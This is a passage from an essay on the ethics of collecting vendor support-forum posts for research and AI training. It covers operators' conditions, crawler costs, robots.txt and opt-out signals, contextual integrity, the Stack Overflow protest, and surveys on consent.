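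Some collectors ask the forum whether their dataset is appropriate. jackfsuia crawled the support forum for CVX, an optimisation package, and used a language model to summarise the posts and remove people's names. The resulting dataset of 4,780 posts was already online when jackfsuia asked the forum about it in *Is it appropriate to release a CVX forum conversation dataset for LLM*. Someone replied that "no one seems to have objected". This is weak evidence of consent, because many of the posters probably never saw the question.

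The lead developer of Discourse's AI features called Julep's work "super cool" and planned to share it as an example. He said that OpenAI's forum already used embeddings to suggest related threads, and that Discourse's software could label sentiment with the same model Julep had used and show the results to administrators. Another commenter, apparently also speaking for Discourse, wrote that "we" are always interested to see people use public data like this, and that closed platforms make this harder.

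Their welcome is good evidence that the software's makers saw nothing improper in the project. But Discourse neither ran the forum nor wrote the posts, and its own rewritten template forbids the kind of automated access that Julep used. The developer's remarks also support the scrutiny argument, because they suggest that a vendor can already analyse its customers' mood in private. Julep's dataset gave outsiders a similar view.

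### Bulk copies and permanence

Some critics argue that scraping is more than fast reading. In its dispute with hiQ, a competitor that was collecting its members' public profiles, LinkedIn compared scraping to long-term GPS tracking, which reveals far more about a person than a passer-by could learn from seeing their car. EFF answered that the only difference in hiQ's access was that LinkedIn disliked it. That may be a good answer to LinkedIn, but it doesn't address the interests of the people in the profiles.

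According to *The Great Scrape*, an article on scraping and privacy law, the US Supreme Court has recognised a reasonable expectation of privacy in location data about cars, even though anyone could see those cars on the road. The Court has also recognised a privacy interest in "practical obscurity", which protects some personal details in public records because they are hard to find. The ruling on cars undermines the claim that gathering public facts in one place has no effect on privacy, but it does not decide what a company may do with forum posts, because it concerns the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government.

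A patient person with a browser could collect everything one customer had written on OpenAI's forum. With Julep's table, they can do it in seconds by sorting on the hashed account number. Real Life recounts a 2010 investigation that found the media research firm Nielsen scraping other kinds of discussion board for highly personal information about posters' mental health. Nielsen says it has stopped.

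Copies also outlast the pages they came from. When someone announced a searchable dataset of 28 million Hacker News comments, a user wished the site had offered a way to delete comments or accounts. But this permanence also makes an independent copy useful against a vendor, because the copy keeps embarrassing threads that a company like Apple removes. It also keeps embarrassing questions that customers remove, and a collector may be unable to tell who deleted what.

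Doctorow accepts that some scraping is harmful. He condemns Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of scraped photos, and argues that a strong privacy law would stop such companies without limiting useful scraping. Posters' protection would then depend on the law where they live and on whether they find out that someone has copied their posts.

Collectors can reduce the harm by keeping the full copy private and publishing only counts and short excerpts. Julep could have reported its findings about bugs that way. But nobody outside the company could then have checked its sentiment labels or searched the posts for faults Julep had missed.

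## The case for letting the forum's operator set conditions

An operator pays for the servers, removes spam and deals with abusive members, so it has an obvious claim to set conditions on how visitors use the site. It has also made promises to posters about deletion and privacy, which it can't keep once somebody else has a copy of the posts. Nobody else is in a position to negotiate for thousands of posters at once.

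Forums are rarely copied just once and with care, though defenders of open collection can fairly say that a single careful copy would put almost no burden on the operator.

### What crawlers cost

LLBLGen Pro is a database tool for programmers, and its maker runs a customer support forum. On 31 January 2026 the lead developer closed the forum to anyone without an account. Bouma (2026), in *Anonymous access to forums has been switched off*, blamed AI training crawlers that kept harvesting the whole forum despite the files he had put in place to disallow it. He gave no figures.

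FreeCAD, an open-source design program, had similar trouble a year earlier, when it reported that AI scrapers were repeatedly overwhelming its forum (FreeCAD, 2025). The project blocked scrapers by the names they gave, but this didn't stop the ones that claimed to be web browsers. Codega (2026) reported in *EN World remains calm amidst a plague of AI bot swarms* that EN World, a news site and forum about tabletop games, had nearly 200,000 bots on it at one time in early October 2026. The site went down on 5 October and came back by the next morning. For part of 8 October, it shut out everyone who wasn't logged in.

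Larger sites have better measurements. At the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, bots account for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, according to slides that Wikimedia presented in 2025. Human readers mostly open popular pages, which Wikimedia copies to servers near those readers. Crawlers also open pages that nobody has read for months, and those requests have to go to a main data centre. A forum full of old threads probably has the same problem on a smaller scale. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reported a 50% rise in Wikimedia's bandwidth for multimedia downloads since January 2024. Wikimedia's staff summed up their position as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not" in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025).

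Offering a bulk download does not necessarily keep scrapers off an operator's web pages. Kernel.org, which hosts the source code of Linux, lets anyone copy the full history with one command, and the discussion archives can be copied too. Ryabitsev (2026) found in *Creepy crawlies* that scrapers instead request the web page for each code change. The site holds 922 near-identical copies of the code, so there are several billion addresses to request. At any moment, 14 processor cores are busy just building these pages, which takes more computing than all legitimate use of the site.

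Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, found that bots disrupted many but not all online cultural collections, and that most institutions noticed the bots only when their sites began having problems. Nobody seems to have done a similar survey of vendor forums.

These costs come from large numbers of bots crawling at once and from crawlers that never stop. Hou and colleagues' crawl of OpenAI's forum was very small compared with 200,000 simultaneous bots. The load gives an operator a good reason to limit how fast anyone copies, but a much weaker reason to forbid slow copying. An operator could reply that each collector sees only its own crawl, while the server has to handle all of them.

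### Deletion and bargaining

Privacy is a reason to let the operator set conditions even when collection puts little load on the forum. When a member of Apple's customer forum deletes their account, Apple removes the profile and keeps the posts in anonymised form, according to its notice dated 27 January 2026. A collector who had already recorded usernames, as Hou and colleagues did on OpenAI's forum, could still connect the person to the posts, and Apple could not prevent it.

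Only the operator sees every deletion as it happens. It could regularly send collectors a list of removed posts and require them to delete those posts from their datasets. This would work far better than each collector crawling the forum again to look for gaps. OpenAI could have required this of Julep if Julep had approached it.

But Apple's promise is narrower than it appears. If a customer closes an account to get rid of an embarrassing thread, the thread stays up without their name, and any identifying details in the text may remain. Operators often keep permanent copies of posts themselves, even when they object to others doing so.

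Posters also can't easily bargain alone, and Julep could hardly have written to every author in its dataset. An operator can agree on a single set of conditions for everyone, covering collection speed, names, deletions and perhaps a fee. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found a similar arrangement among news sites. The Wall Street Journal, Bild, Le Monde and others had licensing agreements with OpenAI and allowed its crawlers while blocking the rest.

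Vendors are in a weaker position than newspapers, which usually hold the rights to what they print, because customers own their forum posts.

### The tools operators use

An operator writes robots.txt as groups of rules. Each group names a crawler, or uses a symbol that stands for all crawlers, and lists the addresses that those crawlers should not visit. This works well for search engines, which announce their names and generally follow the rules, but badly for a one-off project. Julep's script had no well-known name that OpenAI could have listed, so only a rule for all crawlers would have applied to it.

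*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the websites behind a large public collection of images and captions and found that only 3.9% of the samples came from sites that told crawlers in general to stay out. It also found rules against Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive that had supplied the collection's pages, in 353,000 robots.txt files. Common Crawl obeys such rules, so the sites probably added them after it had visited. A vendor that changes its robots.txt file doesn't affect copies that people have already made. Some scrapers also ignore the file, and *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that obedience varies.

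Rate limits cap how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. Wikimedia's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) announced limits across all its data interfaces because automated requests were putting an unsustainable load on its systems. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, also slows heavy visitors down. It prefers this to testing every browser, and it doesn't want to route its readers' traffic through another company. Limits are the mildest of these tools, since a patient researcher can still copy everything. They are less effective against bots that spread their requests over thousands of network addresses.

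A login wall stops most of the crawlers, but it also hurts the vendor. Search engines can no longer read the threads, so the next customer with the same fault won't find the answer by searching the web. Bouma's wall also keeps out archivists and researchers, who didn't cause the problem.

### A shared signal for AI training

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has spent nearly two years on a more precise way for websites to state their wishes. Its AI Preferences working group is writing a vocabulary of uses that a site can allow or refuse, and a method for stating these choices in robots.txt. The August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has two categories, AI model training and search. If two statements about the same material conflict, the stricter one applies. The draft does not require anyone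 to follow these preferences, and it notes that its text doesn't yet reflect consensus in the group.

The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page had given August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard, but the group instead posted another draft in September. According to the IETF mailing list, in early November the group was preparing for a session in San Francisco and asking members about another meeting in February 2027.

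On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which proposes one shared name that a site can put where a crawler's name would normally go. With a few lines, an operator could then refuse training by every participating company without keeping up with a growing list of crawlers. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all committed to support it by 2027. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that anyone can submit such a draft and that it has no formal status, but that adoption by these four companies could make it the standard in practice. OpenAI, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, calls the effort voluntary and promises to implement it "in the coming months".

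The companies will not apply the shared opt-out signal identically. At Google, it will also cover grounding, in which the Gemini model looks up pages to support an answer (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft will stop honouring two older opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will have to switch.

The new signal would do less for a vendor forum than its publicity suggests. Keller and Thomson define training as using material to change a model that generates synthetic content, which covers neither Hou and colleagues' sorting by hand nor Julep's labelling. Like a ban on crawlers, the signal also wouldn't reach people who download a copy such as Julep's, unless the dataset's publisher found a way to pass it on.

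The narrow definition should ease part of EFF's worry that such signals would let site owners veto research. EFF is more worried about another IETF group, Web Bot Auth. It welcomes the group's aim of protecting sites from overly aggressive bots but opposes its work on identifying bots cryptographically. With such identification, a site could admit only approved bots and charge for approval, which would shut out researchers and archivists who cannot pay.

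### The 2024 audit of websites' restrictions

*Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, measured how far websites had gone in refusing crawlers. The 2024 study came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where training data comes from. It audited about 14,000 websites whose text had gone into C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections used to train language models.

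The researchers took the sites that contributed the most text to each collection and added a random sample of 10,000 others. They used the Internet Archive to retrieve monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms from January 2016 to April 2024. Software then sorted the terms by whether they restricted crawling, AI use or both. The team weighted the results by the amount of text each site supplied, so a large forum counted for more than a small blog.

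By April 2024, terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text in C4. Robots.txt files fully barred at least one major AI or archiving organisation's crawler from only about 5% of the text, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Among the largest and best-maintained sites in C4, the figure was 28%. Many operators had therefore restricted crawling in terms that few people read but had not blocked it in robots.txt, the file that crawlers check. A collector who looks only at robots.txt could easily conclude that such an operator doesn't object to crawling.

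The 45% figure includes general bans on crawling, which operators may have written without AI in mind, as well as bans aimed at AI. Some of the bans came years after C4's makers collected their pages in April 2019. The figure also covers only what operators wrote in their terms, which the researchers say most crawlers ignore.

Longpre and colleagues warned that these restrictions would hurt non-commercial AI and academic research as well as companies. Among C4's largest sites, robots.txt barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the text, but it also barred Common Crawl from 13.3% and the Internet Archive from 3.2%. Many researchers depend on those archives because they can't afford to crawl the web themselves. A vendor's blanket ban on automation likewise restricts a university team that wants to count bug reports.

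The team forecast that terms would restrict another 6 to 10 percentage points of text by April 2025. Nobody appears to have checked this, and *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of consent and payment, still relied on the 45% figure in September 2026. Later studies have looked at robots.txt instead. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found in 2025 that about 6% of websites blocked the crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants, while 4% blocked Google's search crawler. These are shares of websites, so they can't be compared with the audit's shares of text. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their lists up to May 2025. None of these studies reports a separate figure for vendor forums.

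### What vendors want from their forums

Wikimedia and kernel.org give their material away, and crawlers bring them mostly costs. A vendor, by contrast, gets unpaid support work from its customers, as OpenAI does from volunteers on its forum. The vendor's claim to have paid for the forum is therefore true of the servers and moderators, but much less so of the answers.

A small vendor whose lead developer has been answering customers for more than 20 years has a better claim to set conditions than a large company whose customers mostly help each other. Bouma's profile on the LLBLGen Pro forum, for example, shows 40,095 posts since August 2003.

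Vendors also use the posts. Under its privacy notice, Apple may use them to improve its products and support pages, prevent fraud, carry out analytics, and give relevant answers to other members. Outside contractors may process the posts, and Apple says it will "endeavor to remove any personal data" first. Apple has at least told its members about this. But a vendor that analyses its customers' complaints and wants to be the only one doing so can hardly argue, on those customers' behalf, that analysis itself is wrong.

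A vendor may not even want to keep AI companies out. Discourse (2026) told forum owners that AI agents now read threads on people's behalf. In the replies, one participant suggested that a brand or support forum might benefit from having its content in training data, since its goal may be to get people an answer quickly. A vendor could reasonably welcome OpenAI's and Google's crawlers and still forbid everyone else to use scripts, including people studying its faults. Robots.txt makes this easy because its rules apply to crawlers by name. No vendor is known to have done this to keep out people studying its faults, but a company like Apple, which removed threads about a faulty phone, has an obvious motive to be selective.

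Keller and Thomson acknowledge that when the operator and the posters want different things, a collector can't tell from robots.txt whose wishes it expresses. The file shows only that a preference came from the server, and the operator may be speaking for itself, for others or for both.

How much weight an operator's condition deserves depends largely on the reason for it. Operators can limit how fast collectors download posts, whatever posters think, because they run the servers. A rule that collectors must drop deleted posts protects posters, so an operator should not be free to waive it for a paying customer. Bans on studying the product mostly protect the vendor, and the people who posted complaints would often be glad for somebody to read them. A collector who ignores such a ban may face legal trouble but has not obviously wronged the posters.

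An operator's permission, like its refusal, does not necessarily reflect what the people who wrote the posts want. In 2024, Stack Overflow, which is not a vendor forum, agreed to supply its content to OpenAI, and some users tried to delete answers they had written.

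## The case for giving posters a say

People who ask for help on a vendor forum expect the vendor and other customers to read their questions, but they seldom hear about the collectors who copy those questions. Those who think posters should have a say in the copying usually cite either privacy or fairness. Privacy matters most to people who ask questions, since they may have described a billing dispute or pasted in a log file from work. Fairness matters most to people who answer, since they weren't paid and somebody else may profit from their work.

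### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, who works on information science at Cornell Tech, developed the theory of privacy that critics of scraping most often use. It is called contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Sharing is normal, and a flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which it happens. To compare two flows, she describes each one by five elements:

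- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "for sale"

Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a textbook for social researchers, notes that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would mind the doctor selling the same records to a marketing company. The sender, subject and records are the same in both cases, but the recipient and the terms of sharing differ.

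Suppose a developer writes on OpenAI's forum that OpenAI has flagged their account and that a client's project has stopped as a result. They include an error log and ask what to do. A collector later adds the post to a dataset with sentiment labels, and a model developer adds that dataset to its training data.

| Element | Forum thread | Sentiment dataset | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The developer | The collector | Whoever supplies the corpus |
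| Recipient | OpenAI's staff, other customers, people searching for the same problem | Anyone who downloads the table | A model developer, and perhaps people who use its model |
| Subject | The developer and the client | The same people | The same people |
| Type of information | An account problem and an error log | The same text, plus a guess at the developer's mood and a code linking their posts | The text, mixed with a great deal of other text |
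| Transmission principle | Shared in order to get help | Free to download, without notice to the developer | Used without notice, and very hard to take back |

As a post moves from a forum into datasets, the people it is about stay the same and its wording hardly changes, but the recipient and the transmission principle (the conditions under which it is shared) change at each step. So someone who says "it was already public" has checked only part of the flow. Nissenbaum makes the same point about court records. A record may be identical in a courthouse file and online, but different people can get it, under different conditions.

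The mood label raises a further problem because it is inferred from the post. Nissenbaum describes a "data food chain", in which people infer new data from data they already hold, and asks whether the norms for the original data also cover the inferred data. The developer told the forum about a flagged account but did not say they were angry, and the label may be wrong.

An information flow that breaks an established norm may still be acceptable. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the old norm, then compares it with the new practice on three grounds: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In medicine, for example, the purpose is health. Confidentiality serves it because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. But doctors may have to report a contagious disease against the patient's wishes,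 because that also serves health.

A support forum exists to get customers' problems solved. Counting complaints about a fault serves that purpose, even if nobody asked the people who complained. Publishing everything each customer wrote may work against it. A customer who expects a permanent public copy might leave out the error log, and on Seqera's forum requests with logs were easier to diagnose. There is no evidence that customers on any vendor forum have left out logs for this reason. Training a model on the posts is harder to judge, because a model that has learned a fix can help the next customer, but the dataset may also go to companies that have nothing to do with the product.

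Nissenbaum's theory depends on knowing a forum's norms, but it is unclear what posters on vendor forums expect beyond strangers reading their threads. She concedes that critics may see established norms as the preferences of the powerful, which is a fair worry when vendors write the terms.

The five elements also leave out what the recipient does with the information. If a company downloaded Julep's table to count bug reports and then used the same file to train a model, all five elements would be the same for both uses. Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded" that the theory should include use, and forum datasets are a good reason to add it.

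### Zimmer's answer to "already public"

In 2008 a team at Harvard released data from the Facebook profiles of a whole year of students at an unnamed American college. The team found viewable profiles for 1,446 of 1,640 students and replaced their names with numbers, but had not asked the students for permission. Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, recounts how he and others soon worked out that the college was Harvard without downloading the dataset. One clue was a remark by the lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, about how first-year students choose whom to live with. The team took the data offline that October, and it was still offline a year later.

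Kaufman defended the project by comparing it to sitting in a public square and taking notes on passers-by, which nobody would expect to require consent. Zimmer called this a false comparison. An observer in a square sees only the people who happen to be there, can't watch them all at once, and learns only what is visible. The Harvard team had a list of names and collected nearly everyone's profile each year, including home state, political views and sexual interests.

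Zimmer then discussed four ways a collector can violate privacy: gathering a large amount of personal information, gaining improper access to it, using it in ways people haven't authorised, and leaving errors that people can't correct. Improper access was a serious problem at Harvard because the research assistants belonged to the university's Facebook network and could see profiles that students had hidden from outsiders. That problem hardly applies to OpenAI's forum, which anyone can read.

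The other three do apply. Julep copied every discussion in the categories it chose, which is far more than a visitor would read. Posters had written to get or give help, and Julep used their posts to study OpenAI's failings. Posters also had no way to correct a label. One person's mild remark about a cheat sheet ranked first among Julep's widely read negative posts, and that person probably never knew it.

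Zimmer also objected to judging privacy only by harm. Kaufman had wondered what hackers could want with the data, and Zimmer replied that taking people's information out of its intended setting and putting it in a database for strangers is an affront to their dignity, even if no one misuses it. Not everyone will accept this argument for support threads, because a question about rate limits reveals much less about a person than a Facebook profile, and its author probably hoped that strangers would find it.

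The argument is stronger for threads that contain sensitive information. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a security company that found about 12,000 working API keys and passwords in a Common Crawl archive from December 2024. The archive covers the general web, but a configuration file pasted into a support thread can expose a key in the same way.

Harvard's board had approved the project, so Zimmer wanted the university boards that approve research on people to learn more about online privacy. Fifteen years later, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) was still urging such boards to look again at scraped datasets they had already approved.

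### Unpaid answers and the Stack Overflow protest

The fairness argument applies more to answers than to questions. People who answer on a forum give their time to help other users, and many object when a company uses their answers to build a product. The best-documented protest took place on Stack Overflow.

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced that it would give OpenAI access to its content through a paid interface and use OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI's *API partnership with Stack Overflow* describes the site's collection as more than 59 million questions and answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*, a user named Ben tried to delete his most highly rated answers. The site does not let users delete popular answers that the asker has accepted, so Ben replaced them with a protest message. Moderators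 restored the answers within an hour and suspended his account for seven days.

Slashdot's *Stack Overflow is Feeding Programmers' Answers To AI* quoted Ben's message, which said that the deal "steals the labour of everyone who contributed". The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reported the moderators' view that posts belong to a collective work and that users can delete them only in exceptional cases. This is reasonable, because deleting an answer takes it away from everyone who might have needed it, and most of those people had no part in the deal. But the moderators' wish to preserve answers for readers does not explain why the company could sell access to them without asking the contributors.

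Stack Overflow relied on its terms, under which users license their contributions to it permanently and irrevocably. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users in ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* (2024).

That figure makes the discontent look smaller than it was. In *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) followed the site's internal discussions from April 2023 to July 2025. The post announcing the OpenAI deal received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes, and the post about a similar deal with Google received 459 more downvotes than upvotes. Moderators also reversed many more edits than usual around the time of the OpenAI announcement, which the researchers thought could indicate sabotage.

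Scholtz and colleagues read 81 of the 328 posts responding to four company announcements, and found complaints about credit, payment, consent, trust and being ignored. One person asked what users got in return for curating a data set for a multi-billion-dollar corporation, and the question received a net 314 votes. A comment from someone who felt "violated, cheated upon, betrayed, and exploited" received 460.

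The study is good evidence of how the site's regulars felt, but weaker evidence of how ordinary users felt. The 81 posts came from people with more than 1,000 reputation points, about 9% of active users, and angry people are more likely to comment. The regulars also wrote and edited much of what OpenAI was paying for, so their view deserves more weight than their share of 100 million accounts suggests.

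The protest didn't stop the deal. In July 2024 Stack Exchange, the company behind the site, stopped publishing regular copies of its data through the Internet Archive. People who download the data from the company must now declare that they won't use it to train a large language model, according to Heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. The company's announcement, quoted in *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (2024), described the change partly as "commercial pressure" on model makers to give something back to the communities whose data they use.

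A contributor answered in *Save the data dump* that the company was protecting its revenue, since it was still selling the same data to AI companies. That September, Stack Overflow said in *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) that the limits should not restrict academic research or efforts to preserve the collection. By July 2025 the company had renamed its data-licensing business, and its partners included OpenAI and Google Cloud.

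Contributors asked for a say, but the company responded by tightening its own control over copies. Contributors still could not refuse training on their answers. Scholtz and colleagues recommend giving them that right, and point to Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of recordings that people donate after giving clear consent.

The site received only 1,442 new questions in July 2026, 99% below its 2014 peak, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Chatbots are a much more likely cause of this decline than the protest. Posting fell by about 25%, compared with similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT came out, well before the OpenAI deal. The number of questions had peaked even earlier, years before generative AI, according to Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask*. Chandrasekar told ITPro, in *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice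 it*, that people who cite the decline know little about the company's wider business.

### Credit on a vendor forum

A reader who commented on the Tom's Hardware article explained the protesters' objection. The reader did not mind Stack Overflow running advertisements beside their answers, but objected to a third party buying the answers in bulk to build something it could charge for. They had answered questions for free because other people had done the same for them, whereas OpenAI had given them nothing for free. In Nissenbaum's terms, the answers were shared under a transmission principle of reciprocity, which the deal replaced with a sale.

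The reciprocity argument is weaker on a vendor forum. Volunteers on OpenAI's forum know that a large company benefits from their work, and they help anyway. But they chose to help with that company's product, not to help Julep, or a rival that trains a support chatbot on their answers.

Removing usernames protects the privacy of someone who asked an embarrassing question, but it also takes credit away from the volunteer who spent an hour answering it. Regulars on OpenAI's forum may want their names on a dataset, while people who posted only once or twice probably don't. Collectors could let each poster choose.

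### What surveys have found

Early surveys covered the use of posts in research, before many people worried about their use in training AI models. In July 2016, two researchers surveyed Twitter users recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. They published results in 2018 for the 268 respondents whose main accounts were public. About 61% had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and 65% said researchers should not be able to do so without permission.

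The same people were fairly relaxed when it came to their own tweets. If a university researcher asked to use one, 53% would agree, 14% would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. The details of the study made a large difference:

| What happens to the respondent's tweet | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Researchers analyse it along with millions of others | 21% |
| A paper quotes it anonymously | 26% |
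| A paper quotes it with the username | 56% |
| Researchers use it after the user has deleted it | 64% |
| Researchers use it and never tell the user | 67% |

Collectors of forum posts could learn a lot from these answers, although the respondents were mostly American and used to taking part in online studies. Julep's charts of sentiment by topic resemble the analysis of millions of tweets, but its published table is closer to quoting with a username, since every row links to the original post.

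People object more strongly to AI training. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners in 2025, asking whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners find getting permission a burden and may gain professionally from skipping it.

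The difference between the groups is probably real, but the 90% figure is less reliable. The researchers recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people swap survey responses, and most respondents lived in Europe. The question was also broad, since "public data" could mean a novel, a family photo or a bug report. Nissenbaum and a colleague had found in earlier studies that when a description leaves out one of the five elements, people assume different things about it.

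Payment may change some people's answers. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) asked X users recruited through Prolific, a site for paid studies, about sharing their data with university researchers. It reports that a marketplace can make people more willing to share, even at low prices.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews to describe a "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw their data from training sets if they knew about the use and had the choice. Some of these people were volunteers who knew what was happening but felt powerless to stop it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collected complaints from social media, including one from a person who had just learned that two years of their comments had been used for training. Neither paper measures how common these feelings are, and collecting complaints selects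 for unhappy people.

No published survey appears to have asked posters on a vendor forum what they think about their posts being collected. The results from Twitter users and the general public could overstate or understate forum posters' concerns. Support posts are usually less personal than tweets, but people often post them because they have no better way to get help, and the text may include details of their employer's systems. A useful survey would tell respondents who wants the data and describe specific cases, such as a count of bug reports, a downloadable table of full posts, and a chatbot trained on the answers.

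### The Community Archive

Some collectors have used only posts that people chose to contribute. *The Community Archive* (Duderstadt, Vendrov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dataset, of 5,374,594 posts from X. It is a useful test of whether consent can work at scale, though X is very different from a vendor forum.

Contributors ask X for a copy of their own data, which arrives by email after a few days as a zip file. They then upload it to the archive's website. They can leave out their likes or publish only data from certain dates, and they can delete their contribution later. The archive does not take private messages, email addresses or deleted posts.

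The archive's privacy policy is unusually frank that others may use the posts to train language models, and that someone malicious could use them to infer things about a contributor's psychology or to write targeted phishing messages. The researchers replaced account names with codes in the released dataset, partly to protect people whom contributors had mentioned but who had not signed up themselves. The policy gives the organisation behind the archive the right to release the data under the MIT licence, so contributors who later delete their posts cannot stop others from using existing copies.

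With consent, the researchers collected 5.4 million posts from just 244 accounts, an average of about 22,000 each. People on OpenAI's forum averaged about five posts each, so 244 typical posters there would contribute only about 1,100.

A collector could do better by approaching the regulars. In Hou and colleagues' copy, the 75 accounts with the highest trust level had written 15% of all posts. That is few enough people to write to individually, and they have the best claim to credit. But a dataset of only their posts would contain mostly answers, with little from the customers whose products had failed.

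Duderstadt and colleagues expect the contributors in their sample to be more technically minded, more aware of privacy, or more closely tied to particular communities than X users in general. The new words whose spread they traced include "tpot", "vibecamp" and several that look like account names, which suggests that many contributors moved in the same circle. The archive also has less data after June 2024, when fewer people were uploading.

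An opt-in copy of a support forum would leave out people who never saw the request to take part. That would include anyone who asked one question in 2022 and never came back, and many of those who gave up on the product or whose accounts the vendor had closed.

### When asking everyone is impracticable

Opponents of a consent rule have two good objections. Writing to every poster is unrealistic, as it was for Julep, and a rule that counted silence as refusal would remove many of the most critical posts, because unhappy customers leave. If Haque and Csallner had needed a reply from everyone who posted an accessibility report on Cursor's forum, they might have ended up with only a handful of reports, and Cursor would have looked more accessible than it was. A forum operator that controlled the requests could bias the dataset further by asking only its happiest members.

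These objections are convincing for research that counts and describes complaints, but they don't justify publishing every post in full. They also give little support to a company that wants the posts as training data, because it isn't trying to hold the vendor to account, and leaving out some posters would only make its corpus smaller.

Nissenbaum's theory also does not require consent in every case, because consent is only one of many transmission principles, and notice is another. In the 2016 survey, 80% of respondents wanted to know if a researcher used their tweet, and 83% would have wanted to read the article. A collector could announce the project in a forum thread before publishing anything, leave time for people to opt out, and post the results there afterwards. People who would object but never saw the thread would stay in the data. Asking after release, as jackfsuia did on the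 CVX forum, comes too late to stop people from copying the data.

An announcement reaches only people who still read the forum, so someone who has left would be included in the dataset without knowing it. The operator could also delete the announcement, and the collector would then have to publish it somewhere that fewer posters would see it.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies" as another way to deal with people who can't be reached. Users and non-users hear evidence, discuss a proposed use of data and decide for everyone. In one imagined case, an assembly refuses to let companies train models on images that people had already uploaded to social media, because nobody could have foreseen generative AI when they agreed to the original terms. Another assembly could reach a different decision about images uploaded since.

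The same reasoning would be weaker on OpenAI's forum, where people were writing about language models from the start and might have guessed that somebody would train a model on their posts. Cursor's customers would have little reason to be surprised either. The reasoning would be stronger on an old forum for printers or industrial equipment.

An assembly could speak for people who have left the forum, which an opt-in form cannot do. But it would also bind members who disagreed with its decision, and somebody would have to pay for it. If the vendor paid and chose the members, the assembly might refuse research that the vendor disliked. No vendor forum is known to have tried one, so how posters would decide is unknown.

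## The case for judging each project by its purpose and safeguards

Research ethics guidance mostly gives no general rule on whether public posts may be copied. Researchers who follow it decide project by project, considering what the copy is for, how sensitive the posts are, how the project could harm the people who wrote them, and what the team will do to prevent that harm. They also consider the operator's rules and the posters' wishes, but neither is decisive alone.

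Haque and Csallner's search of Cursor's forum for accessibility complaints does well by this standard because it could benefit disabled users and needed only a few hundred threads. Quoting those threads would still require care, because a complaint about unreadable text can reveal a disability. Julep also had a reasonable purpose, but a reviewer applying the same standard would probably have approved its analysis and objected to its release of every post in full.

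### What the guidelines and ethics boards cover

The best-known guidance comes from the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an academic society that published guidelines in 2002, 2012 and 2019. AoIR (2019) presents the third set as a supplement to the first two. It covers big data, AI and every stage of a project, including what happens after collection. The 2019 guidelines were still the latest AoIR named when it announced a roundtable on ethics for August 2026.

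Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, summarise AoIR's advice on consent. AoIR accepts that asking everyone is impracticable in some big data projects, and recommends that, before publication, researchers ask the people they want to quote. This suits a support forum well, because a team can message the few posters it wants to quote.

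The 2019 guidelines predate the rush to collect text for language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics*, AI training and platforms' new restrictions on data have renewed attention to the subject.

Many projects that copy public posts never get a full review from a university ethics board. US rules count a project as research on human subjects if the researcher interacts with living people or obtains private information that can identify them. Copying a public thread involves no interaction, and boards often regard the thread as public information, which puts the project outside the rules. A board may also class a project as exempt if it involves human subjects but carries too little risk to need a full review.

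Both outcomes depend mostly on how the researcher gets the information. A board told only of a plan to count bug reports has not considered what would happen if the team later published the posts. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, reports that the study's exemption held only "as long as the project remains the same".

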